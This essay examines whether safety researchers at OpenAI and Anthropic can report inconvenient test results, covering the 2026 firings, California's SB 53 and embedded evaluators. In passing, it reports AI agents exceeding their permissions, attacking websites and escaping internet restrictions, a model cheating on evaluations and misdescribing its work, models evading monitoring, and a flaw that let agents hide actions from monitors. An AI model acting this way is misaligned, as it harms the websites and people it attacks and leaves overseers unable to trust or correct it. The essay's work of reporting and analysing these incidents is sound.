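Rules seem to have mattered less than one might expect. OpenAI paused the long-running model though no published rule required it, and released GPT-5.3-Codex without meeting a written requirement, at least on the more natural reading of that requirement. The promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch dates from May 2025, after o3, so it may help explain why OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 differently from o3. But the promise was also in place when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated unusually often in METR's tests. Cheating on a test task is not quite the same as misleading a customer, but it is close enough to suggest that the promise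 was not the only thing that stopped GPT-6.1.

Support from senior people is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. Jain may have fought for the decision on GPT-6.1 or only announced it. With the GPT-4o update, outsiders don't know whether a senior person took the testers' side and lost.

How much a company had to give up also mattered. OpenAI could suspend an internal model without disappointing customers, and it could drop GPT-6.1 while still selling GPT-6 Astra. Staff who want to stop all training are asking for far more, and neither company has agreed to that so far.

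### Candor, or a reaction to public incidents?

OpenAI was under pressure when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and were later found to have used similar but less extensive methods on Australian government and United Nations websites. The week before the decision, OpenAI had halted training of its most powerful models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra as a separate case.

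That is true in the sense that OpenAI found the faults in its own tests. No outsider knew about them, so if the testers had kept quiet or softened their results, the company would have had no obvious reason not to launch in October. Somebody reported an inconvenient result accurately, and it reached people who could act on it.

But the public incidents probably affected what those people did with it. In late September, an executive deciding whether to release an agent that ignored its limits knew that any accident would look like a repeat of the Hugging Face incident, this time involving customers. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because businesses don't want to buy an assistant that exceeds its permissions and misdescribes its work. The decision is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would give up revenue for safety without public scrutiny.

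The companies can also benefit from holding back publicly. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on November 30 the leaders of both companies pointed to their own voluntary pauses when they called for stricter rules. The pauses may still have been sincere, and rules that bound every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing again. But this benefit gives a company a reason to publicize the warnings it heeds and not mention those it overrules.

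The evidence that candor alone can change a release would be stronger if a company had canceled a profitable launch over a result no outsider knew about, while not already in trouble. OpenAI's pause of the long-running model comes closest, since it happened before the attack on Hugging Face and without any known outside pressure, but OpenAI had no launch at stake.

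## What happens to staff who press a concern?

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The news gave OpenAI's staff new reason to consider what might happen to them if they report an inconvenient result. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. They say the company fired them because they had pressed it on safety and worked closely with outsiders.

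### What the three had been working on

The researchers Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into it. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

All three had helped write a 2025 paper that urged developers to preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. Developers lose that ability if their models write down fewer steps and do more of their reasoning internally, as numbers nobody can read. In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing such designs. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub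 Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. These details come from a later Wall Street Journal article, which ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

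There was some basis for the worry. In a letter published in September, Senator Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged its Astra model would be harder to monitor and more prone to try to evade monitoring (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). The three were warning that OpenAI might lose a method it uses to find test failures, and are not known to have reported a failed test themselves. Such a warning is similar to reporting an inconvenient result, but harder to prove.

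Korbak had also argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access to investigate the attack. OpenAI said that Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry.

### What each side says

In a statement on October 9, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach went beyond what the three had described in public, that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and that it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It gave no details, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

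OpenAI told NPR that the three employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). This suggests their contact with the evaluator was part of the complaint.

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge. According to Korbak, the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but it did not specify what he had said or when, and it put nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

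Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much" to third-party safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), he wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

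Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. The company had once given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she said she had asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but nobody did.

On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that they had served OpenAI's mission, followed the company's norms at the time, and coordinated their outside contacts with directors and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to let its safety researchers speak openly with those elsewhere.

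OpenAI's research leaders replied that they strongly agreed with these recommendations. That is slight evidence against the charge of retaliation, since it would be odd for the company to fire people for views it shares. But it is easy to agree that monitoring and outside evaluation are good, and the argument inside OpenAI had been about whether to give up particular designs and how much to let outsiders see.

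### The phones and the disappearing messages

Later in October, the Wall Street Journal reported how the investigation unfolded. On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the story "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told employees it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the three, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones.

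Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' conversations with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set these messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information, and the three said they had never shared any outside OpenAI. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. He may be right, since they limit what a hacker can steal from a phone, but they also prevent an employer from checking what its staff told an outsider about its most valuable secrets.

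This account makes OpenAI's position more plausible than it looked on October 8. Korbak's post that day did not mention Signal, although he and Balesni later said that executives had cited the disappearing messages as a reason for firing them. A company looking for a leak has cause to worry if employees' chats with its main suspect have disappeared. But OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being the newspaper's source, and deleted messages do not prove that anyone leaked.

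The article explains Wang's dismissal less fully. She said she had opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it immediately and told nobody else what it contained. OpenAI told the Journal that it didn't have a problem with the access itself, but its reason for dismissing her remains unclear.

### What would settle the dispute?

Both sides accept that the three had argued for better monitoring and that Korbak's job included working with METR. OpenAI does not dispute that Wang had access to the inbox, and neither side disputes the use of disappearing messages. The two sides disagree about whether the three broke clear rules and whether OpenAI would have fired other people for doing the same.

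| Open question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Did Balesni have permission to share what he shared? | OpenAI's authorization, and the version he gave Greenblatt |
| Did Korbak break a clear rule in talking to METR? | The instructions he received as its contact, and any surviving messages |
| What did Wang do wrong, in OpenAI's view? | The access logs for the inbox, and her report of the mistake |
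| Was the leak the real reason? | Executives' messages about the three from before September 1 |
| Did OpenAI treat others the same way? | The outcomes for other employees it investigated |

The last question is probably the most useful, but the answer depends on which employees are in the comparison. Suppose 40 employees used Signal with outsiders, 8 of them had openly criticized the company on safety, and OpenAI fired 3 of the 40. If it ignored their views, the chance that all three would be critics is

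(8/40) × (7/39) × (6/38) ≈ 0.6%

That would look very much like retaliation. But the investigators were interested in people who talked to Greenblatt, and safety critics are much more likely to do that. If only 10 employees had been in touch with him, including the same 8 critics, the chance that all three would be critics is about 47%. These numbers are invented, but they show why all three being outspoken is weak evidence of retaliation by itself.

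Some evidence may no longer exist. If the deleted messages were harmless, they would have been the researchers' best defense. OpenAI could still publish its findings with the technical secrets removed. The company says it is silent for privacy reasons, but the three researchers could waive their privacy.

In a letter dated October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave the company until November 13 to reply, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. A letter from individual members of Congress can't force a company to answer, but a lawsuit over the dismissals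 could require OpenAI to produce its records.

### What the firings cost everyone else

Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But staff would likely be afraid even if OpenAI had a good reason to fire all three.

If an employee would lose $2 million in shares by being fired from OpenAI, and she thinks raising a problem carries a 1% risk of dismissal, her expected loss from raising it is $20,000. If the firings lead her to put the risk at 5%, the expected loss rises to $100,000, though no rule has changed. Her estimate can rise even if she doesn't believe that OpenAI retaliated, because she can't tell which rule the three broke and therefore whether she might break it too.

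OpenAI could reduce this harm without rehiring anyone by telling staff exactly what they may discuss with an evaluator and which apps they may use. Korbak wants companies to adopt clear rules of this kind. Such rules would also help employers by making it easier to show that an employee had broken one.

In a similar case, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo warning that the company was not protecting its secrets well enough against foreign spies, and shared it with the board after a security incident. He said the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so, according to thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He said the stated reason was that he had leaked information by sending a safety document to outside researchers, and that he had removed anything sensitive from it first. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his departure.

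His case resembles Balesni's, since both men say they removed secrets from a safety document before showing it to someone outside. The two disputes suggest that safety researchers and OpenAI's managers often disagree about which information is sensitive, but they don't prove a pattern of retaliation.

### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI once asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. If they refused, they risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

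Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he resigned in April 2024. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his net worth. Vox obtained and published the agreements the following month, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so and that he was embarrassed by it. OpenAI dropped the provision, released most former employees from the promise not to criticize and let Kokotajlo keep his shares.

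If Altman was right that nobody had lost equity, the threat had worked without OpenAI carrying it out. People who signed could not even explain their silence. Kokotajlo made the clause easier to challenge by treating the money as already lost, but few people could afford to do the same.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat reprinted the letter in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the letter, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

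They asked companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism;
- let staff report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise;
- support a culture in which current and former employees can criticize the company openly;
- not retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

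The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and that many of the dangers the signatories worried about were not yet illegal. OpenAI has since adopted some of what they wanted, including anonymous internal reporting, but it still treats leaks to the media as misconduct. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that in August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman to show how OpenAI had changed its employee agreements so that staff could report to federal regulators without penalty.

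### What California's law protects

California's SB 53 partly closed the gap the signatories had described. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting certain dangers, and from using contracts to prevent such reports.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A tester of dangerous capabilities would probably qualify, but a salesperson who happened to see a worrying result would not, and neither would an outside contractor.

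An employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a *catastrophic risk*, meaning a risk that one incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or loss of control;
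- the company has broken SB 53 itself, for instance by failing to follow its published safety framework or by misleading the public about whether it has done so.

SB 53 protects an employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or to evaluators such as METR.

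Suppose a tester responsible for biology evaluations at OpenAI learns that managers have cut the testing window for the next model from three weeks to five days, and she reports this to the attorney general. SB 53 covers employees in her job and reports to the attorney general. Whether it also covers the content of her report depends on what else she knows, because the law sets no minimum time for testing and OpenAI's framework doesn't commit the company to a fixed number of days.

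| What the tester reports | Does SB 53 probably protect her? |
|---|---|
| Only that the window is shorter | No |
| The short window caused OpenAI to release the model without a test its framework requires | Yes, as a suspected failure to follow the framework |
| OpenAI said publicly that it had completed the required tests, and she knows it had not | Yes, as a suspected misleading statement |
| Early results suggest the model could help a novice make a deadly virus, and managers canceled the follow-up | Probably, as a specific and substantial danger |
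| Any of these facts, but to a journalist instead of the attorney general | No |

SB 53 does not require an employee to be right, as long as she has reasonable cause for her belief. But even if the law had existed when sources complained about the testing of GPT-4o and o3, it would have given them little protection, because they mostly said that there was too little time, and they spoke to journalists.

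Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is broader. It protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of the law to the government or their managers. It could help the salesperson who learns that OpenAI has broken SB 53, but it would not help the tester whose only complaint is the shorter window, because the company may not have broken any law.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and report such disclosures to its officers and directors at least quarterly. This makes the board more likely to hear about a complaint of rushed testing.

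Under SB 53, if an employee goes to court and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons.

This could matter to Korbak, Balesni and Wang if they could show that they held covered jobs, that their internal warnings described a specific and substantial danger or a violation, and that those warnings contributed to the decision. A general argument against a type of model design might not be specific enough. SB 53 would not protect their conversations with Greenblatt, even if they were about the same danger. An employer could therefore object to the outside conversation without objecting to the internal warning.

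The California Attorney General may be more willing than before to act on a report. He is already suing OpenAI, and in the complaint he quotes current and former employees on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the near future.

### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. It would cover contractors and both current and former employees in every state. They could report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Anyone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, back pay and damages, and an employment contract could not waive these rights.

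The Senate referred the bill to a committee, and Congress is not known to have passed it. Without it, staff have federal protection only if their concern falls under an older law, such as those on securities fraud.

The bill would help an employee who has evidence of a particular danger, but it would do less for one whose only complaint is that testing was too short. That employee would have to argue that the shorter testing period created a substantial and specific danger, and the missing tests might be the only way to find out whether it did.

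### How embedded evaluators change the risk

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company and can use some of its internal systems. They can make candor less risky for staff, because an employee who answers an authorized evaluator's question is doing her job. They may also find a problem in the company's records, so that no employee has to report it. How much they help depends on whom they can talk to and what they can publish.

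Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun one such arrangement, giving a team from METR "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

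METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and legally privileged material. METR may tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

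These terms would have avoided much of the confusion in Korbak's case, but Anthropic told its staff not to share model architectures, the internal designs of its models, because it considers the risk of a leak too high. Architectures were what worried Balesni and his colleagues. An Anthropic employee who thought a new design would hide a model's reasoning could probably describe the effect to METR but could not show it the design.

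OpenAI tried a more restricted version earlier in the year, from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and had to use OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

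OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Unlike in some of their earlier work, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

METR could tell readers more about an exercise earlier in 2026, which covered OpenAI and three other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know it considered whether the redactions mattered. If evaluators can't discuss redactions, readers can't tell whether a company removed a password or the most worrying finding. An employee who knows what is missing would have to break confidentiality to tell them.

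OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a further round of assessments in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said they would get "deep access" to internal models and systems. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack and can speak freely only with staff the company has approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

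If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. So if an employee goes to Apollo because she doesn't trust her managers, they could learn of it before she has explained the problem. OpenAI says the assessors can ask to talk to additional employees, which helps if an assessor already knows whom to ask for.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumors, but asking OpenAI for confirmation may reveal who talked. If only four people on the approved list know about a test, a manager has a one in four chance of guessing the source.

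Apollo has some protection against pressure from OpenAI. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions and whether OpenAI declined to confirm an employee's account. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

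The assignments are narrow. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations, which test for behavior such as deception. thezvi points out that none of the four organizations is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. An employee who knows that testers skipped a required step would still have to take it to a manager, the internal reporting channel or the attorney general.

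## Does belief in AI risk make people speak when it costs them?

An employee who knows that testers skipped a required step has several places to report it and several reasons not to. Some people at AI companies have spoken up anyway, and many of them believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Perhaps the belief made them do it. The argument has three steps:

1. Incentives at an AI company favor silence about inconvenient results.
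2. Conviction gives a person a motive to speak that money does not offset.
3. So a team with convinced members will report more inconvenient results than a team without them.

No known study has tested this inside an AI company, for instance by comparing what staff believe with how much they report. The evidence comes from studies of other workplaces and from people who left AI companies and explained why.

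### Why employees keep quiet

The first step has good support, although money is only part of the reason. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full time. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. Most of the 34 thought colleagues knew about the issue and were also keeping quiet.

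The interviewees could give more than one reason for staying silent. Thirty percent feared being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, 25% thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing a promotion. About a third mentioned their own lack of experience or rank. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes later research by Elizabeth Morrison and two colleagues, which also found that feeling powerless plays a key role in silence.

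Belief in AI risk might ease some of these worries. Someone who thinks lives are at stake may care less about looking like a complainer, but she has no more reason than anyone else to speak if she expects managers to ignore her. One finance worker in the study watched his company push out a coworker without explanation. He felt "a moral imperative to act" but in the end "did nothing".

The 40 interviewees were volunteers from one university, and the researchers asked them specifically about times they had kept quiet. The study therefore shows how these people understood their own silence, but not what share of problems go unreported. Their reasons probably apply at AI companies too, with some differences. A sought-after AI researcher can find another job more easily than most people, but may have far more money in shares. And at a company that prides itself on safety, reporting a danger might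 improve a tester's reputation, at least as long as it doesn't delay a launch.

People who expose wrongdoing publicly can seriously damage their careers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than the auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they wouldn't come forward again.

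That figure overstates the risk of ordinary reporting, because the study covers only frauds that became public. If an employee told her manager about a problem and the manager fixed it, the case would not be in the sample. The figure is a better guide to what might happen to an AI employee who publicly accuses her company than to one who asks for another week of testing.

### Do people who care more report more?

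The largest study that bears on the second step gives it qualified support. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) used a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Of these, 3,770 said they had seen or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. The study compared 1,764 who had reported it to someone able to act with 1,312 who had reported it to nobody.

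The study tested 14 possible influences on reporting at once, including job satisfaction, fear of reprisal and how fair people thought their agency was. The best predictor was concern for others, which the survey measured with statements such as "Making a difference in society means more to me than personal achievements". Each additional point on a five-point scale went with 32% higher odds of reporting. Each additional point of worry about disloyalty, such as harming the agency's reputation or upsetting coworkers, went with 12% lower odds.

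Odds are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them into percentages. In the group the researchers compared, 57% had reported what they saw. Applying the study's results to that average gives roughly the following:

| If an employee scores one point higher on | Chance of reporting, starting from 57% |
|---|---|
| Concern for others | 64% |
| Knowing which official bodies handle reports | 61% |
| Worry about disloyalty | 54% |
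| Doubt about the evidence or its seriousness | 53% |

Moral concern is modestly associated with more reporting. Knowing where to take a problem is associated with an increase more than half as large as the one for moral concern, and a company can teach that fairly easily. Doubt about the evidence is associated with less reporting, which matters at AI companies because the evidence is often ambiguous. A tester who had five days instead of three weeks may suspect that she missed something without being able to say what.

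There are two reasons to be cautious about the main result. People answered the survey after deciding whether to report, and those who had reported may have wanted to describe themselves as caring. Also, the survey measured concern for others partly by whether people said they would "go to bat for the rights of others" despite ridicule. That is close to asking whether they speak up, so it would produce some correlation with reporting even if concern itself had no effect.

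To address the first problem, the researchers ran a smaller study in which 150 American workers described their values before learning that the survey was about whistleblowing. Only concern for others and loyalty significantly predicted what people said they would do. Such intentions are an unreliable guide to behavior, since fear of reprisal in the federal survey predicted people's stated intentions but not whether they had reported anything.

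*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) found in five studies that people who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. Encouraging participants to think this way also increased actual reporting in an online marketplace. But earlier research was mixed. Dungan and his coauthors cite a field experiment in which people who scored higher on moral reasoning were less likely to report.

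I expect the effect to have the same direction at AI companies, but not the same size. The federal employees had no shares in their agencies. Sixty percent of what they saw was waste, and only 4% was a danger to public health or safety. Caring about other people is also broader than believing that AI is dangerous, since a tester could care a great deal about others and still think the model is harmless.

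In the federal survey, four in five of those who reported something used only internal channels, and concern for others did not significantly predict who reported outside the organization. If staff who worry about AI risk behave similarly, most of their extra candor will happen in meetings and emails that the public never hears about.

### Standing up to a room that disagrees

A tester with an alarming result may face a group of colleagues who think the model is ready. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) studied similar pressure in *Opposing torture*. They also measured something closer to conviction by asking participants how far their opinion reflected their core moral values and beliefs about right and wrong.

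The participants were 163 psychology students who had said they opposed torturing suspected terrorists. Each learned by computer what four other students, who were fictitious, thought and then gave their own opinion. In one version of the experiment all four supported torture, and in the other, one of them slightly opposed it. Participants then gave their opinion again in private.

Eighty percent of the students expressed less opposition to torture than before. On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), the average moved from −2.28 to −0.20. Students moved 0.32 less for each additional point of moral conviction on a five-point scale, even after the researchers accounted for how certain the students were and how important they thought the issue was.

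This effect is small compared with that of the pressure. The average conviction score was 3.71, and a student with the maximum score of 5 would have moved roughly 1.7 points instead of the average 2.1. Conviction explained only an extra 2% of the differences between students. Having a single ally reduced the shift by 0.86 points, the same reduction as 2.7 more points of conviction would give, although the ally had expressed only slight opposition.

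When the students answered again in private, their opinions hardly moved back. Some may have been reluctant to contradict what they had just said, but others seem to have changed their minds. Similarly, a tester who arrives at a launch meeting worried might leave believing that the result is probably fine, without anyone having silenced her.

The experiment differs from work at an AI company in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. The students dealt with strangers for about five minutes and had nothing to lose. Employees have careers at stake, and their colleagues can offer arguments as well as opinions. But testers usually have data. They also have to answer factual questions, such as whether a model can help someone make a virus, and they can't do that with strong moral feelings.

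The result about allies may be more useful than the one about conviction. If one person in a meeting says she is worried about a test, a colleague with weaker views may find it easier to agree. A convinced employee could therefore make a team more candid even if she is not much braver than the others.

### Money can make people speak too

The second step of the argument assumes that money can't offset conviction. Dyck and his coauthors found that money also strongly influences whether employees expose fraud. When a company defrauds the US government, a whistleblower can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These cases are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. Those who won such cases received $46.7 million on average.

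Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap remained when the researchers controlled for some of those differences. The 2007 version of *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* also found no increase in frivolous suits, so rewards did not seem to attract bad accusations.

If a reward can bring more people forward, the prospect of losing valuable shares can presumably keep people quiet. The study did not measure moral beliefs, so it doesn't show whether employees with strong convictions respond less to money than others do. It does suggest that people can be candid for reasons other than conviction. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees from retaliation but doesn't pay them a share of any penalty. AI companies may therefore depend more on conviction than hospitals do, but that doesn't show that conviction is strong enough to make employees speak up.

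Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, became famous for warning her bosses about its accounts, but Dyck and his coauthors credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with starting the chain of events that exposed the fraud. Likewise, the AI company employees who became well known for speaking up may not be the ones whose reports mattered most.

### What three resignations cost

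A costly signal is an action that requires a sacrifice someone insincere wouldn't make. If an employee gives up a fortune to leave a company she says is dangerous, she probably believes what she says. Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his OpenAI shares in 2024 is one example, but other resignations are harder to interpret.

**Jan Leike** co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that leaving was "one of the hardest things I have ever done", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*. Fortune (2025) reported that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI reportedly never gave his team the 20% of its computing power it had promised.

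Leike criticized the company when departing critics could still lose their vested shares under its exit agreements, so he may have taken a financial risk. But he joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work, which most whistleblowers can't do. He also complained about priorities and resources, not about a particular model failing a test.

**Jacob Coxon** gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September 2026. He had worked there for four months, and employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest. He said he therefore no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, shortly after his first ones would have vested.

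Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and might have gained from damaging its rival. But he attacked OpenAI too, writing "Neither company is acting responsibly" in posts that reached more than 100 million people. He may have benefited from the attention, but someone who cared mainly about money would probably have waited two more months.

His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but weak evidence of candor about test results. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that as the race continued, people under pressure might "skip steps in the oversight process". He also said that models often detect when they are being tested. This is a serious problem for evaluations, but developers had already written about it in their system cards.

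He also had little time to see how Anthropic handles bad news. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to what he saw in three years "at the lab", but he spent most of that time at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining rather than on safety tests.

**David Robinson** was much closer to the testing. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. In October 2026 he explained in the Atlantic why he had quit. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

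Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system and then strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and it had recently done both.

He had worked on 12 safety reports, so few people could judge OpenAI's testing better. But the newspaper's account of his essay does not identify a launch that the company should have delayed, and whether he objected at the time is unclear. He may have done so many times in private, or his view may have changed gradually as the models became more capable. Outsiders would have learned more from an example of a result that OpenAI had brushed aside than from his resignation.

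All three resignations suggest that people can believe in AI risk strongly enough to make some personal sacrifice because of it, which supports part of the second step. But none of the three people is known to have resigned because the company ignored a specific test result, and they criticized it publicly only as they left or afterwards. Someone who stays and speaks candidly also risks losing influence over colleagues, which is different from giving up a job.

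### Does one convinced person change a team?

Arithmetic supports the third step. If five testers know about a bad result and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. If one of the five is convinced of AI risk and has a 40% chance instead, the figure rises to 61%. These numbers are invented, but they show that one employee who is more willing to report can make disclosure more likely even if the others are no braver.

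But if she resigns and nobody replaces her, the chance falls to 34%, lower than with five ordinary testers. Conviction can make someone more likely both to speak up and to leave, so over time it could make a team more or less candid.

OpenAI lost many safety-minded staff in 2024. Fortune (2024) listed eight people, including the cofounder John Schulman, who left after Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever. They may not all have left in protest. But a company that loses its most worried staff may hear fewer warnings, and its executives could mistake this for good news.

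International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon at first decided only to leave. "I thought I can't be part of this anymore," he said. If he had done only that, Anthropic would have lost a worried person because of his conviction, and no one outside would have been told why.

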